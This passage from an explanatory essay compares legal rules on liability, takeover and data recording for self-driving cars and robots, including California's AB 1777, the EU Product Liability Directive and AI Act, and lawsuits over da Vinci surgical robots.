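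Germany has a separate rule for cars that drive themselves but still have a driver. The driver may look away from the road but must take over immediately if the car asks, or if obvious circumstances show that it can no longer drive properly. A driver who ignores smoke pouring from the bonnet can't argue that the car never asked them to take over. The rule is clearer for a British user-in-charge, because responsibility changes mainly when the car demands that they take over.

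### California's driverless cars

California requires manufacturers to show that they can cover at least $5 million in damages before they test or deploy autonomous vehicles on public roads. Beyond that, ordinary negligence and product liability law decides who pays for a crash. If a remote worker's careless answer causes a car to hit a cyclist, the worker's employer will normally be liable.

Traffic tickets were a problem for years because California law provided only for ticketing a driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, AB 1777 has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice goes to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and is not a fine, but the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit, which is a much greater threat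 to a large fleet than a traffic ticket.

AB 1777 also lets emergency services order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area, and it requires that emergency services be able to speak to the company's remote staff. Companies that test cars without drivers must train their remote operators and maintain a communication link with each car. The state reasonably doesn't treat every remote worker as a driver, since someone who answers a question about a traffic cone has much less control than someone who steers the car with a joystick. But workers who only answer questions still need training that reflects the harm a wrong answer could cause.

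### Recording who was driving

These rules are hard to apply unless someone can establish whether a person or the machine was driving. The most detailed international rule on recording this is UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that have adopted it. Cars approved under it must record each time the system switches on or off, each demand to take over and each emergency manoeuvre. If the driver overrides the system, the record must show which control they used: the steering wheel, the brake or the accelerator.

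That would have captured McGee's foot on the pedal. But the record gives times only to the nearest second and doesn't include images from the car's cameras. It is better evidence of who was in control than of whether that person had a reason to intervene. The ethical black box that Winfield and Jirotka proposed for robots would store much more.

German law also requires a car with a driver to record its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, or the system prompts the driver to take over. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must store data when the technical supervisor intervenes, when the vehicle malfunctions, and when there is an accident or near miss.

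US federal law standardises the "event data recorders" in ordinary cars but doesn't require manufacturers to fit them. The required data doesn't include whether an automated system was driving. However, manufacturers must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator if such a system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. California requires autonomous vehicles to store their sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision. A 30-second record would cover McGee reaching for his phone, but not the braking warning 66 seconds before the crash or any of his earlier lockouts.

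### The European Union's new product liability rules

A record helps a victim only if the victim can obtain it. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive addresses this problem directly. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older products. EU countries must write the new directive into national law by the same date.

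The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a robot, as a download or through the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A digital service that a product needs to work, such as a continuous supply of traffic data, can count as a component. The supplier of the ten-year-old map, who fitted none of the usual roles, might therefore be liable alongside the manufacturer if the robot were civilian and depended on a map service.

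A manufacturer also remains responsible for what it controls after the sale. It can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when it left the factory if a later update made it dangerous, or if the company failed to supply an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. These rules partly answer Matthias's worry about machines that change after release, because a victim seeking compensation doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the change.

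The rules on evidence work in steps:

1. The claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Courts also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, courts presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

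The Florida judge required proof of bad faith before she would consider treating Tesla's alleged defect as established. The European presumption depends on the failure to disclose, whatever the reason, so a company that negligently loses track of its data runs a bigger risk in Europe. The claimants in Benavides had recovered the data before the trial, so a European court might have seen no need for the presumption.

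The directive also treats overrides differently, because the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim full compensation even if someone else's act contributed to the harm. If a European court found the car defective in a case like McGee's, a bystander like Angulo could claim all of his losses from the manufacturer, rather than 33%, and the manufacturer could then pursue the driver under national law. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award far less for injuries than American juries do.

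A victim's own fault can still reduce the award. If a robot injures the operator who has just overridden it, the manufacturer may be able to blame the operator for the override, which it can't do with a passer-by.

The directive covers only defective products. If a robot worked properly and an operator's bad decision caused the harm, the victim has to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

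### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for building and using AI, and a breach can matter in a later claim. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control.

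The Act therefore guarantees a negative override. The power to reverse an output might also let an operator reverse a robot's refusal to act, but nothing in the Act clearly requires a robot to carry out an action it has classified as unsafe. When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which is similar to the two-person rule in Arkin's design.

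The organisation that uses a high-risk system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer who puts an untrained night porter in charge of twenty robots would struggle to show that it had met this standard. The system must log events automatically, and the provider and the organisation using it must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. If someone brings a claim two years after an accident, the logs may be gone unless they asked for them early.

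Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a robot is defective if it lacks a stop function or a log that the law requires. This gives manufacturers a financial reason to comply beyond the Act's fines.

The oversight and logging duties are not yet in force. They were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties won't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its detailed rules on overriding a machine therefore don't directly cover the two kinds of machine that have prompted most of the argument.

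### When a surgeon takes over

In June 2005, surgeons at Bryn Mawr Hospital in Pennsylvania set out to remove Roland Mracek's prostate with a da Vinci surgical robot, but the robot displayed error messages and would not work. A representative of the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, helped the team try to fix it for about 45 minutes. The team then operated with ordinary laparoscopic instruments instead. Mracek later suffered bleeding, erectile dysfunction and pain, and he sued Intuitive.

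In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), a federal court ruled against Mracek without a trial. It held that a jury could not judge such a complex machine without an expert, and Mracek had no expert evidence of a defect or of a link between the breakdown and his injuries. An appeals court agreed the following year. The robot had stopped working, but that didn't show that the surgeons would have done better if it had kept going, or that the delay had harmed him.

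Under the new European rules, a court might have presumed a defect from the obvious malfunction alone. Mracek would still have needed to prove that the defect caused his injuries, unless he could show that proving this was excessively difficult and that the defect was a likely cause. He could also have asked the court to order Intuitive to disclose the robot's error logs.

The British handover rules fit this case badly. A surgeon controls a da Vinci robot's instruments from a console, so there was no self-driving period in which the manufacturer had taken over responsibility. The surgeon was in McGee's position rather than a user-in-charge's, although a surgeon who has stopped to fix a robot has much more time to think than a driver at 62 mph. The British approach would be more useful if a future robot stitched a wound by itself and then signalled the surgeon to take over. A regulator would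 first have to decide which tasks the robot could do alone and how much warning a surgeon needed.

A manufacturer may also have to warn the hospital about a robot's risks, because hospitals decide which surgeons may use it. In 2008 a surgeon in Washington State performed his first unsupervised operation with a da Vinci. The patient, Fred Taylor, suffered serious complications, and the surgeon switched to open surgery. A jury cleared Intuitive, the manufacturer, but in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017) the state's supreme court ordered a new trial because the jury should have considered whether the company had adequately warned the hospital as well as the surgeon. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer of delivery robots could have to warn a company that buys a fleet of them and decides who supervises them.

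Germany's rule that a vehicle's keeper pays regardless of fault would transfer easily to delivery robots. They share pavements with people who never agreed to any risk, and their owners can buy insurance. The rule would be harder to justify for surgery, where the patient has consented to some risk and was already ill, so a bad result may have nothing to do with the robot. The recording rules would transfer to both. Even without a new law, a hospital can require any robot it buys to record every error message and the moment when a person takes over.
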